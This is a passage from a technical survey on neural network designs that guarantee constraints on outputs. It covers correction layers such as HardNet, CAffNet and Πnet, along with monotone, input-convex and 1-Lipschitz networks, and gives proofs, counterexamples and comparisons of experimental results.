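Here the designer could delete y ≥ 0, but other sets need all their rows. With two outputs, HardNet can enforce a parallelogram but not a triangle, because a triangle has three sides in different directions. It also can't enforce the set that softmax handles when there are three or more probabilities, because keeping n probabilities nonnegative takes n rows and making them add up to 1 takes another.

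### How much error the correction adds

Let g be a permitted function. By the universal approximation theorem, some network f is close to g, but f may violate the constraints, and correcting it could move it away from g. Min and Azizan prove that the error grows by a limited factor:

‖g(x) − P(f)(x)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖g(x) − f(x)‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Since g satisfies the bounds, a sum computed from f can violate a bound by at most its difference from the same sum computed from g. The vector of violations therefore has norm at most ‖A‖ times the original error. A⁺ converts these violations into a change in the outputs and stretches them by a factor of at most ‖A⁺‖. Counting lower and upper violations separately gives the 2, and the original error gives the 1.

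If the domain is closed and bounded and A(x) is continuous, this factor has a maximum K. Choosing f within ε/K of g then keeps the corrected function within ε of g, so HardNet is approximately complete.

K can be large when two rows are nearly parallel. Take the constraints y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 0, and let the target be (0, −1). A network that outputs (0.01, −1) has an error of 0.01. This output violates the first constraint but satisfies the second, since y₁ + 0.01y₂ = 0. HardNet lowers y₁ to 0 and keeps y₁ + 0.01y₂ at 0, which gives (0, 0). The error is now 1, a hundred times larger.

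Moving to the nearest permitted point would have given (0, −1), with no error. More generally, this move cannot increase the error when the permitted set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let p be the nearest point to f in the set, and g any other point in it. The angle at p between the directions to f and to g is at least 90°, so the side from f to g is the longest in the triangle, and p is closer to g than f is. HardNet moves to the nearest point when there is one constraint, but not always when there are several.

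### What the experiments measured

Min and Azizan first tested HardNet on a function of one input between −2 and 2, with a different one-sided bound on each of four intervals. They trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested on 401 points from the whole range, 40% of which had no training data. They compared HardNet with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations (a soft constraint), and DC3, an iterative correction method that Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021. In a second run, the training points covered the whole range. The figures are averages over five runs:

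| Method | Mean squared error, trained on [−1.2, 1.2] | Largest violation | Mean squared error, trained on [−2, 2] | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Soft penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

HardNet's error was much lower in the first run because the bounds contain a lot of information about the target. At x = −2, both the target and its lower bound are 5. At x = 2, the target is −2 and the upper bound is −1.5. Looser bounds would have helped less with the missing data. When the training data covered the whole range, HardNet's error advantage disappeared, but it was still the only method without violations.

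The constraint in this experiment switches between a lower and an upper bound, so A(x) jumps and does not meet the theorem's continuity condition. Even so, with one constraint the correction cannot increase the error at any x.

A larger test used the network as a fast substitute for an optimisation program. For each input x, it had to output 100 numbers that minimise a given objective subject to 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. That makes 100 constraints on 100 outputs, the most that HardNet's rank condition allows. IPOPT, a conventional solver, provided the reference:

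| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Largest violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 | none |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Soft penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.61 | 3,607 |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.69 | 1,344 |

The plain network's objective was lower than the solver's only because its outputs violated the constraints. HardNet's objective was within 1.3% of the solver's, and DC3's was within 12%.

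HardNet can have the same training problem as clipping. If a network violates as many constraints as it has outputs, the bounds alone determine the corrected output, so small changes to the weights don't affect it. Min and Azizan argue that this problem is rare when training uses many examples at once, because other examples still change the weights. For the 100-variable problem, they trained without the correction layer for the first 100 passes through the data.

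### Iterative corrections

DC3 begins with the equalities. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the program solves the equations for the rest. The same choice of outputs to solve for has to work for every input, and there may be no such choice. Min and Azizan give the example x·f₁ + (x − 1)·f₂ = 1. The equation doesn't contain f₁ at x = 0 or f₂ at x = 1, so neither output can be solved for at every input.

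DC3 then takes a fixed number of small steps that reduce the inequality violations while preserving the equalities. It accepts nonlinear constraints, but the violations are guaranteed to approach zero only if the constraints are linear and the number of steps grows without limit. The result also depends on the step size, which the designer must tune.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer that computes the permitted point nearest to the network's original output, for convex sets that may change with the input. For linear constraints, it adds a variable for each bounded weighted sum. The permitted set is then the overlap of a flat set, where all the equations hold, and a box, where all the bounds hold. Finding the nearest point in either one separately is easy. The layer alternates between the two, with a pull towards the original output, and the sequence converges to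 the nearest point in the overlap.

After finitely many iterations, Πnet satisfies the equalities exactly, because it takes its output from the flat set, but it satisfies the inequalities only to a tolerance. For soundness even to within a tolerance, the same number of iterations would have to be enough for every input and every setting of the weights. If each iteration halved the violation, for example, ten iterations would reduce a violation of 1 to about 0.001, but a violation of 1,000 only to about 1. Tests of a trained network can't rule out inputs or weights for which the chosen number of iterations is too small.

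If the designer can prove a bound on the remaining violation, tightening the inequalities by that amount makes the guarantee exact. For example, the layer could aim for y ≤ 0.999 when the real limit is 1. Otherwise, the program can check each output before using it and run more iterations if the check fails. The check takes little compute.

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, and its violations were well below their threshold of 0.001. It solved 1,024 such problems in 0.28 seconds, while IPOPT took almost three hours. DC3 took only 0.025 seconds, but its training diverged with the default settings. It trained after they reduced its step size to 10⁻⁸, but its violations were too large for practical use.

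### Exact corrections for more general sets

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove HardNet's rank condition without iterating. They write all the constraints as A(x)y ≤ b(x), with each equality as two inequalities. If the network's output f violates any of them, the layer considers every group γ of constraints, up to as many at a time as there are outputs. For each group it computes a candidate:

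f − A_γ⁺(A_γ f − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w

The first two terms give the nearest point to f where the constraints in the group hold with equality, if one exists. The last term moves this point along the surface where they hold with equality, by an amount that depends on w, the output of a second trainable network. The layer discards every candidate that violates a constraint and outputs the remaining one closest to f.

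At least one candidate always remains, however many constraints there are. Any non-empty set defined by linear inequalities has a smallest face, often a corner, and some group of constraints defines that face. The candidate for that group lies on the face, so it is permitted whatever w is.

CAffNet may have to try as many as 2^m − 1 groups of constraints for m inequalities. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 inequalities, and there were 1,023 groups. A thousand test problems took 1.3 seconds with CAffNet and 26 seconds with IPOPT. HardNet took 0.002 seconds, but its rank condition did not hold and it violated almost every equality. The 100-variable problem above would have 150 inequalities and more than 10⁴⁵ groups. A reduced version of CAffNet, which tries only single constraints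 and groups of the largest size, would still have to try about 2 × 10⁴⁰ groups.

CAffNet's output can also jump. Suppose the network has two outputs, the constraint is y₂ ≤ 0, and w = (1, 0). An output of (0, 0) satisfies the constraint and stays unchanged, but (0, 0.001) moves to (1, 0). If the specification permits only continuous functions, CAffNet is not sound for it.

With w = 0, the layer moves to the nearest permitted point and the jump disappears. This also gives a short proof of approximate completeness, because a network can compute w = 0 and moving to the nearest permitted point cannot increase the error. Zhao and colleagues reached the correct conclusion, but their published proof has a gap. It compares the output with a candidate that may violate a constraint.

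Zhao and colleagues also added the layer to a robot controller only after training. The robot got stuck near an obstacle, but it reached the goal area with a controller trained with the layer in place.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, address the training problem of corrections that push many different outputs to the same boundary point. Their layer starts from an anchor u₀ strictly inside a convex set. For a network output u, let q(u) be u itself if u is permitted, and otherwise the point where the line from u₀ to u leaves the set. The layer outputs

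p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q(u) − u₀)

where r increases towards 1 but never reaches it. For the interval from −1 to 1, with u₀ = 0 and r(ρ) = ½ + ½ρ/(ρ + 1), the outputs 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 become 0.3, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.995. Different inputs to the layer always give different results, so the layer never discards the direction in which training should move.

Like softmax, this layer approaches the boundary without reaching it, so it is approximately but not exactly complete. It also moves outputs that were already permitted, so it is unsuitable for adding to a finished network. For linear constraints, a formula gives the point where the line leaves the set. For other convex sets, the program searches for it along the line by repeated halving. The guarantee is still exact if the program always keeps the last point it found inside the set, because it can then stop at any time with a permitted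 output.

In a test on investment portfolios with 11 assets and a limit of 25% on each, the new layer reached a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70. Moving to the nearest point gave 0.44, and RAYEN, an earlier method that stops at the boundary along the same line, gave 0.60. In a test on sending taxis to 150 zones, the new layer, RAYEN, DC3 and an adapted HardNet all served 84% of demand, so the portfolio result may not carry over to other tasks. The new layer took about 0.9 milliseconds there, while DC3 took 17 and HardNet took 14.

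Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, move most of the work to before training. They first find a "safe" function whose output is permitted for every input, then mix it with the output of an ordinary network:

output = (1 − α) · ordinary output + α · safe output

The layer uses the smallest α that satisfies all the constraints. For example, if the limit is 10, the ordinary output is 14 and the safe output is 4, then α = 0.4 and the result is 10. A formula gives α directly, so the layer doesn't iterate and its guarantee is exact.

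The safe output should stay well inside the limits. If it lies exactly on a limit, even a tiny violation of that limit by the ordinary network makes α = 1, so the safe output completely replaces the ordinary one. Constante Flores and colleagues therefore look for a safe function that stays as far inside the limits as possible. Finding the best one is intractable in general, so they consider only functions that are linear plus a constant.

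Such a function may not exist, even when every input has a permitted output. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and require that

- y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 and y ≥ −x₁ − x₂ − 1
- y ≤ 1 − x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₂

The product x₁x₂ satisfies all four constraints, but no linear function plus a constant does. The constraints force y = 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and y = −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear function plus a constant would have to equal both 1 and −1 at the centre of the square, which is the midpoint of each pair of corners.

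The table compares the designs, taking "exact" to mean exact apart from rounding:

| Design | Permitted sets | Guarantee | Keeps permitted outputs unchanged | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | linear, independent rows | exact | yes | no more rows than outputs |
| DC3 | linear or nonlinear | none after a fixed number of steps | yes, if the equalities hold | tuning and iterations |
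| Πnet | convex | equalities exact, inequalities to a tolerance | to a tolerance | iterations for every input |
| CAffNet | linear | exact | yes | number of groups, possible jumps |
| Soft-radial projection | convex, with an anchor inside | exact | no | never reaches the boundary |
| Decision rules | linear | exact | yes | a safe function must exist |

For a few independent linear constraints, HardNet is the simplest choice. With many linear constraints and a known point inside the set, soft-radial projection is fast and exact. Πnet suits large problems in which a small, checked violation is acceptable. All these layers work on one input at a time, so none guarantees a requirement on pairs of inputs. A correction can also destroy a property the network already had, such as monotonicity.

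### Non-convex sets

Every layer in the table with an exact guarantee needs C(x) to be convex. Without convexity, a continuous correction that keeps permitted outputs unchanged may be impossible. Suppose an output must be at most −1 or at least 1. A continuous layer that sends some numbers to −1 and others to 1 would also produce the forbidden values in between. All its outputs must therefore stay on one side, so the architecture cannot represent any permitted function with values on the other.

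Even a connected set can cause the same difficulty. If a position in the plane must be at least 1 metre from a post, a theorem of topology rules out any continuous correction that leaves all permitted positions unchanged. A change of coordinates solves this case. The network outputs a number u and an angle v, and the last layer places the position 1 + max(0, u) metres from the post in direction v, so the result is always permitted. If the inputs form a box, every continuous permitted function can be written with a continuous u and v, which an ordinary network can approximate. The architecture is therefore sound and approximately complete, but obstacles of other shapes need other coordinates. Grontas and colleagues suggest this approach for future work, along with replacing a non-convex set by a sequence of convex approximations.

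Sometimes a designer can replace the non-convex requirement with a convex one for each input. Min and Azizan did this for a simulated robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. For each obstacle they used a function h of the robot's state that is positive at a safe distance, and required that

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h, for a fixed α > 0

The closer h gets to 0, the more slowly this condition allows it to fall, so h never becomes negative. The robot's commands affect its motion linearly, so at each state the condition is a linear constraint on the commands, which HardNet can enforce. HardNet had no violations and an average cost of 519, compared with 948 for a conventional safe controller. A network trained with a penalty had a lower cost, 480, but violated the condition.

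This substitution makes the specification stricter, because it also forbids some motions that would have missed the obstacles. The architecture can be approximately complete for the new specification and still be unable to produce some safe behaviour that the original allowed. The safety guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves.

No efficient correction is likely to work for all non-convex sets. The equation y² = y forces an output to be 0 or 1. Linear inequalities on many such outputs can express scheduling and other problems for which finding even one permitted answer is NP-complete. A layer that always found a permitted output quickly would solve these problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

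## Monotone, convex and Lipschitz functions

Correcting one output at a time can't guarantee monotonicity, convexity or a limit on slope, so designers build these properties into each layer. If every step has the property and combining steps preserves it, the whole network has it, and the proof of soundness takes a few lines. But the steps may also share a property that the specification doesn't mention. If combining steps preserves that property as well, every function in A has it, so the architecture can't represent any permitted function that lacks it. The soundness proof doesn't reveal this limitation, and the only sign of it during training is that the error stops falling.

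### Why non-negative weights with ReLU are too restrictive

A network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions is monotone, whatever its biases, by the same argument as for threshold units. Some designers instead penalise negative slopes at the training points, but this is a soft constraint and does not guarantee monotonicity at other inputs.

If the activation is ReLU, the network is also convex, which means that the straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The proof needs two facts:

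- A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, plus any constant, is convex.
- The maximum of two convex functions is convex, so max(0, z) is convex whenever z is.

The inputs themselves are linear and therefore convex, so every unit in every layer computes a convex function of the inputs.

Many monotone functions are not convex, including those with diminishing returns, such as crop yield as a function of fertiliser. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives the example of √x between 0 and 1, which every network that computes a convex function misses by at least ⅛ somewhere. To see why, suppose a convex function N stays within e of √x. Then N(0) ≤ e and N(1) ≤ 1 + e, so convexity gives N(¼) ≤ ¾N(0) + ¼N(1) ≤ ¼ + e. But N(¼) must also be at least √¼ − e = ½ − e, which requires e ≥ ⅛. Adding units, layers or data therefore cannot bring the maximum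 error below ⅛.

Designers used to avoid the problem by using activations that flatten on both sides, such as the sigmoid, because these are not convex. But the resulting network can represent only bounded functions, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data. Training is also slow wherever the activation is nearly flat.

### Activations that flatten on alternating sides

The mirror image of ReLU, min(0, z), is flat for positive inputs instead of negative ones. It also never decreases, so using it preserves soundness, but the convexity argument no longer applies because the function is concave. Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, used both activations with non-negative weights to model biological and chemical systems. However, they added batch normalisation, a rescaling step, to "soften" the constraint, and reported monotonicity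 for most test points but not all.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that alternating the two activations makes the family approximately complete. Two layers are enough to approximate a step function:

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − ½))

This function is 0 up to x = −1/(2α), rises linearly to 1 at x = 1/(2α), and stays at 1 from there. With α = 1000, the ramp is 0.001 wide. Mikulincer and Reichman had already proved that threshold units with non-negative weights can approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube with three hidden layers. Replacing each threshold with a steep ramp extends this result to the two activations, but uses more layers than necessary.

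Sartor and colleagues then reduced the number of hidden layers back to three. Their theorem covers any finite set of points with monotone target values, and any non-decreasing activations that flatten on alternating sides. The following is a simplified version of the construction for ReLU and its mirror image. The points p₁, …, pₙ are numbered so that their target values satisfy y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, and xₖ and pᵢₖ are the k-th coordinates of x and pᵢ.

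1. ReLU units compute rᵢₖ = max(0, xₖ − pᵢₖ), which is positive if x exceeds pᵢ in coordinate k.
2. Mirrored units compute sᵢ = min(0, λ(rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + …) − 1). This is −1 if x exceeds pᵢ in no coordinate. It is 0 if x exceeds pᵢ by at least 1/λ in some coordinate.
3. ReLU units compute tⱼ = max(0, 1 + s₁ + … + sⱼ₋₁). This is 1 if all these s are 0, and 0 if any of them is −1.

The output is y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)t₂ + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)tₙ. Every weight is non-negative because the targets are in increasing order.

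Now let x = pₘ for one of the points, and let λ be large. For j > m, tⱼ is 0, because pₘ does not exceed itself in any coordinate. For j ≤ m, tⱼ is 1 unless pₘ lies at or below some earlier point pᵢ. In that case monotonicity implies yₘ = yᵢ, so the jth term has weight zero. The remaining terms add up to yₘ.

To get from points to functions, the proof of approximate completeness uses a grid so fine that the target f changes by at most ε between the lowest and highest corners of each cell. The network equals f at the corners. Since both are monotone, their values inside a cell lie between their shared values at those two corners, so they differ by at most ε. This step relies on soundness, because an unrestricted network could match f at the corners and still be far from it in between.

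The repaired family is still not exactly complete, even for continuous piecewise linear functions. With two inputs, every crease in the graph follows a line on which some unit's input is zero. The weights are non-negative, so increasing both x₁ and x₂ along an upward-sloping line would make that input positive, and the crease therefore can't slope upwards. The function max(x₁, x₂) is monotone, but its crease is the rising line x₁ = x₂, which the network can only approximate with a fine staircase.

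Sartor and colleagues also show that a designer can use ReLU throughout by making all the weights non-positive instead. Since min(0, z) = −max(0, −z), the minus signs turn every other ReLU into min(0, z). Each weight matrix is non-increasing in its inputs, so the number of matrices must be even for the network to be non-decreasing. A network with three hidden layers has four matrices, so it meets this condition.

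### What monotonicity costs in size

One hidden layer of threshold units with non-negative weights can represent every monotone function of 0/1 inputs, but not every monotone function of real inputs. Suppose the target is 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). These values are monotone because (1, 1) is not below any of the other points. A hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t that is off at both (2, 0) and (0, 2) has 2w₁ < t and 2w₂ < t, so w₁ + w₂ < t and the unit is also off at (1, 1). Since the output is 0 at the first three points, no unit that affects it switches on between (0, 0) and either (2, 0) or (0, 2). No such unit can then switch on between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output at (1, 1) is also 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's published example omits (0, 0), but the argument then fails if the output has a bias, because two threshold units that test x₁ ≥ 1 and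 x₂ ≥ 1, added together with a bias of −1, fit the other three points.

They leave open whether two hidden layers are enough for approximation. With three, fitting n points in d dimensions takes dn + 2n units. For a function whose slope is at most L, their bound on the number of units needed for an error of ε is

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)^d

For ten inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹⁶ units. A particular function may need far fewer, but some monotone functions need many units only when the network must also be monotone. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate with a number of units polynomial in d. Any threshold network with non-negative weights that comes within ½ of this function everywhere needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some fixed α > 0.

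The function comes from the theory of logic circuits. Éva Tardos found a monotone function of bits that small circuits can compute with NOT gates, but that requires exponentially large circuits if only AND and OR gates are allowed. Intermediate results that decrease when an input increases can be useful even if the final output never decreases, and non-negative weights rule them out. The theorem concerns threshold units, so it doesn't settle how large networks with non-negative weights must be when they use ReLU and its mirror image.

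### Input convex networks

Sometimes convexity is what the designer wants. A convex function has no false minima, so a program can reliably find the input that minimises it, and image reconstruction and optimal transport both use learned convex functions. An *input convex neural network*, or ICNN, relaxes the monotone design to allow functions that fall as well as rise. Its layers compute

z₁ = W₁x + b₁, and then z_ℓ = W_ℓ ReLU(z_(ℓ−1)) + V_ℓ x + b_ℓ

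The matrices W₂, W₃ and so on, which act on hidden units, must have non-negative entries. W₁ and all the V_ℓ, which act directly on the input, can have entries of any sign. A linear function of the input is convex whatever the signs of its coefficients, so every unit is still convex by the proof above.

With unlimited depth, this restriction excludes nothing. Every convex, continuous piecewise linear function is the maximum of some linear functions plus constants, ℓ₁, …, ℓₚ, and an ICNN can add them one at a time:

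max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ) = ℓₖ + max(0, max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ₋₁) − ℓₖ)

The earlier maximum has weight 1, and ℓₖ comes directly from the input, so its weight may be negative. The family of ICNNs of all depths is therefore exactly complete for convex piecewise linear functions, and approximately complete for continuous convex functions on a closed, bounded region.

This construction is impractical because it has one unit per layer and about as many layers as the function has pieces. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) ask whether an ICNN of fixed size can compute every convex function that an unrestricted ReLU network of the same layout can.

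An ICNN can compute every convex function that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute. Each hidden unit bends the graph along a line, upwards if its output weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Units that bend the graph along the same line can be merged into one unit plus an affine term. After merging, no other unit can cancel a unit's bend near a point where only that unit switches, so the function is convex only if every output weight is non-negative. For example, 2·max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is convex despite its negative weight, and merging its two units gives x + max(0, x), which an ICNN can compute.

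With two hidden layers the answer is no. Gagneux and colleagues' counterexample has two units in each. Let a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), and let

f = max(0, −a + b − 1) + max(0, 2a + b − ½)

The weight of −1 on a breaks the ICNN rule, but f is still convex. Its first term is positive only when b > a + 1, and then the second term is positive too. So f equals max(0, 2a + b − ½, a + 2b − 3/2), which is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions.

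Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units each computes f. The difficulty is easiest to see if the first layer computes a and b. Where x₁ and x₂ are positive, f has a crease along x₂ = x₁ + 1, so some unit in the second layer must switch there.

- Suppose the unit is on above the line. Its input must fall as x₁ rises, which a non-negative weight on a cannot achieve, so x₁ must enter directly with a negative weight. The crease is then tilted where x₁ is negative, but f's crease is horizontal there.
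- Suppose the unit is on below the line. To keep the crease horizontal for negative x₁, it must receive x₁ only through a. Its output then bends upwards at x₁ = 0, even where x₂ is negative and f is 0 on both sides. Every bend in an ICNN is upwards, so nothing cancels it.

Using an ICNN for a compact convex network can therefore exclude some permitted functions, but adding units or layers recovers them. Gagneux and colleagues also describe an exact convexity check for small trained networks, so a designer can train without the ICNN restriction and test for convexity afterwards.

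### How many layers the restrictions cost

Bakaev and colleagues show that an ICNN needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. An unrestricted ReLU network needs only two, by the theorem of Brunck and colleagues. An ICNN cannot use the knockout tournament, because max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v) subtracts v. It can subtract v if v comes straight from the input, but not if v is the winner of an earlier round. Bakaev and colleagues note that the depth falls to the order of log n if the units output the larger of two values instead of applying ReLU.

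For every k, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of only three inputs that an unrestricted network can compute with two hidden layers but an input-convex neural network (ICNN) cannot compute with k hidden layers. An ICNN can compute the function with a constant times k² layers.

Networks with non-negative weights everywhere and only ReLU have a similar cost. Suppose a warehouse starts empty, its stock changes by x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on successive days, and the stock can't fall below zero. The final stock is given by

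m₁ = max(0, x₁), and then mₙ = max(0, xₙ + mₙ₋₁)

This formula is a monotone network with n hidden layers. Bakaev and colleagues prove that no monotone ReLU network with fewer hidden layers computes mₙ, although two are enough if the network doesn't have to be monotone.

### Which functions do monotone ReLU networks compute?

These networks are always monotone and convex, so they are sound for a specification that requires both properties. They are not complete for it, because the slope of such a network in each input also never falls when any input rises. As the inputs rise, a unit can switch on but never off, and switching on adds slopes that are at least zero. The function max(x₁, x₂) is monotone and convex but lacks this property, since raising x₂ from 0 to 1 at x₁ = ½ lowers its slope in x₁ from 1 to 0. These networks therefore can't approximate it on the unit square, a result that Bakaev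 and colleagues prove for average error too.

Adding this third property to the specification still does not give an exact match. Bakaev and colleagues study functions that scale with their inputs, so that F(cx) = cF(x) for every c ≥ 0. With two inputs, the three properties are enough: every such piecewise linear function has a monotone ReLU network with at most two hidden layers. With three inputs they are not. The function

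max(0, x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

has all three properties, but no monotone ReLU network of any size computes it. Nobody yet has an exact description of the functions these networks compute, so nobody can write down a specification for which they are both sound and exactly complete, other than "whatever such a network computes".

### Limits on slope

A function is *1-Lipschitz* if it satisfies the slope limit ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Unless stated otherwise, ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. A limit other than 1 only requires rescaling the output. One use of such a limit is to protect a classifier against small, deliberate changes to its input. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the scores together form a 1-Lipschitz function, no change to the input smaller than the gap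 between the top two scores divided by √2 can alter the choice. A gap of 0.5 protects against every change of length below 0.35. This guarantee holds whether or not the chosen class is correct.

To build such a network, the designer limits the *spectral norm* of each layer's matrix W, which is the stretching factor ‖W‖ from HardNet's error bound. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the network multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most the product of its matrices' norms. If every norm is at most 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers rely on the product of the norms.

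The product can be far too pessimistic. ReLU networks usually compute the absolute value as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The first matrix sends x to (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, so its norm is √2. The second adds two numbers and sends (1, 1), which has length √2, to 2, so its norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, although |x| never has a slope steeper than 1. Dividing both matrices by √2 satisfies the limits, but the network then computes |x|/2.

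Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that no ReLU network computes |x| exactly if all its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, showed more precisely that such a network with one output has at most one linear piece with slope 1 or −1, while |x| has two. To keep the full slope, every unit that contributes to it must be on. ReLU bends the graph by switching units on or off, so part of the slope is missing on the other side of the bend, and later layers with norm at most 1 can't restore it.

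### Sorting instead of ReLU

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it loses no slope, and it never increases the distance between two vectors. Sorting the pair (x, −x) gives (−|x|, |x|), which already contains the answer. To respect the spectral norm, scale both matrices by 1/√2:

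x → (x, −x)/√2 → (−|x|, |x|)/√2 → |x|

The last step subtracts the first entry from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2. Both matrices have norm 1.

Their completeness theorem uses different norms, and a claim that cites it should match them:

- The network has one real output, and GroupSort sorts groups of two.
- The domain is a closed, bounded set, with distances in the p-norm for some p.
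- The first matrix has p-to-∞ norm 1. For Euclidean distance, this means that its longest row has length 1.
- Every later matrix has ∞-norm 1, which means that the largest sum of absolute values in any row is 1.

Under these conditions, the networks are sound, and they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on the domain as closely as desired. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies if the family meets two conditions. For any two points and any two values that the Lipschitz bound permits there, some network in the family must take those values, and the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. The maximum can be built by placing two networks side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping the larger. Placing the weight matrices side by side leaves the row sums unchanged, but it can raise the spectral norm above 1. Anil and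 colleagues therefore could not prove the approximation result for spectral norms, which are the usual choice in practice.

In their experiments, networks with spectral limits tried to learn functions shaped like cones with slope 1. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
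| Sorting in pairs | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With enough layers, a network that sorts in pairs can compute any function that one that sorts whole layers can, so the difference between the last two rows comes from depth and training.

### ReLU networks can approximate what they can't compute

Results like these led many researchers to conclude that ReLU was unsuitable for networks with norm limits. Whether it is depends on the norm.

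If the limit is on row sums, ReLU networks can't even approximate |x|, as Anil and colleagues report from earlier work by Huster, Chiang and Chadha. For a network N with one input, a short proof uses the quantity D = N(1) + N(−1) − 2N(0), which is 0 for a linear function plus a constant. Applying ReLU to a function with slope at most 1 keeps D between −1 and 1 if it was there already, and so does taking a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. So D is between −1 and 1 for every such network, but it is 2 for |x|. An approximation with error e changes D by at most 4e, so e is at least ¼.

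ReLU networks are approximately complete if the limit is on spectral norms. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) proves this for any number of inputs and outputs, and the proof was checked in Lean. Such networks can approximate |x| as closely as desired but cannot compute it exactly.

The proof replaces the target with its values yᵢ at finitely many sample points xᵢ. In a space with extra dimensions, it starts each sample at (xᵢ, 0) and turns it towards (0, yᵢ) in J small steps. The steps are small because the allowed operations shrink whatever they turn. A single 90° turn would shrink it to zero, but a turn through 90°/J multiplies its size by cos(90°/J), so J steps keep cos(90°/J)^J of the original size. Ten steps keep 88% and a hundred keep 98.8%. Each step is a limit of many projections onto half-spaces, and ReLU layers with norm at most 1 compute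 these projections exactly on a bounded region.

The theorem also settles the question Anil and colleagues left open. The larger entry of the sorted pair (t, 0) is max(0, t), so sorting networks with spectral limits can reproduce ReLU networks with the same limits and are approximately complete too. Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues had already shown in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) that, under these limits, sorting and the absolute value give the same set of functions on a bounded region, and ReLU gives only a subset.

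Goujon's result does not make ReLU a good choice in practice. The networks may need enormous depth, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find the right weights. A designer who wants to keep ReLU can add a direct path around it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀ max(0, Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

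These layers are 1-Lipschitz. With one input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x + 2·max(0, −x), which equals |x|.

Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can compute every real-valued, piecewise linear, 1-Lipschitz function exactly. However, these networks have an unrestricted matrix in front, and the theorem covers only the settings for which the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, so the family is not sound without a separate check. A second family, with norm limits on every layer and a fixed width, is sound and approximately complete.

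### Enforcing the norm limits

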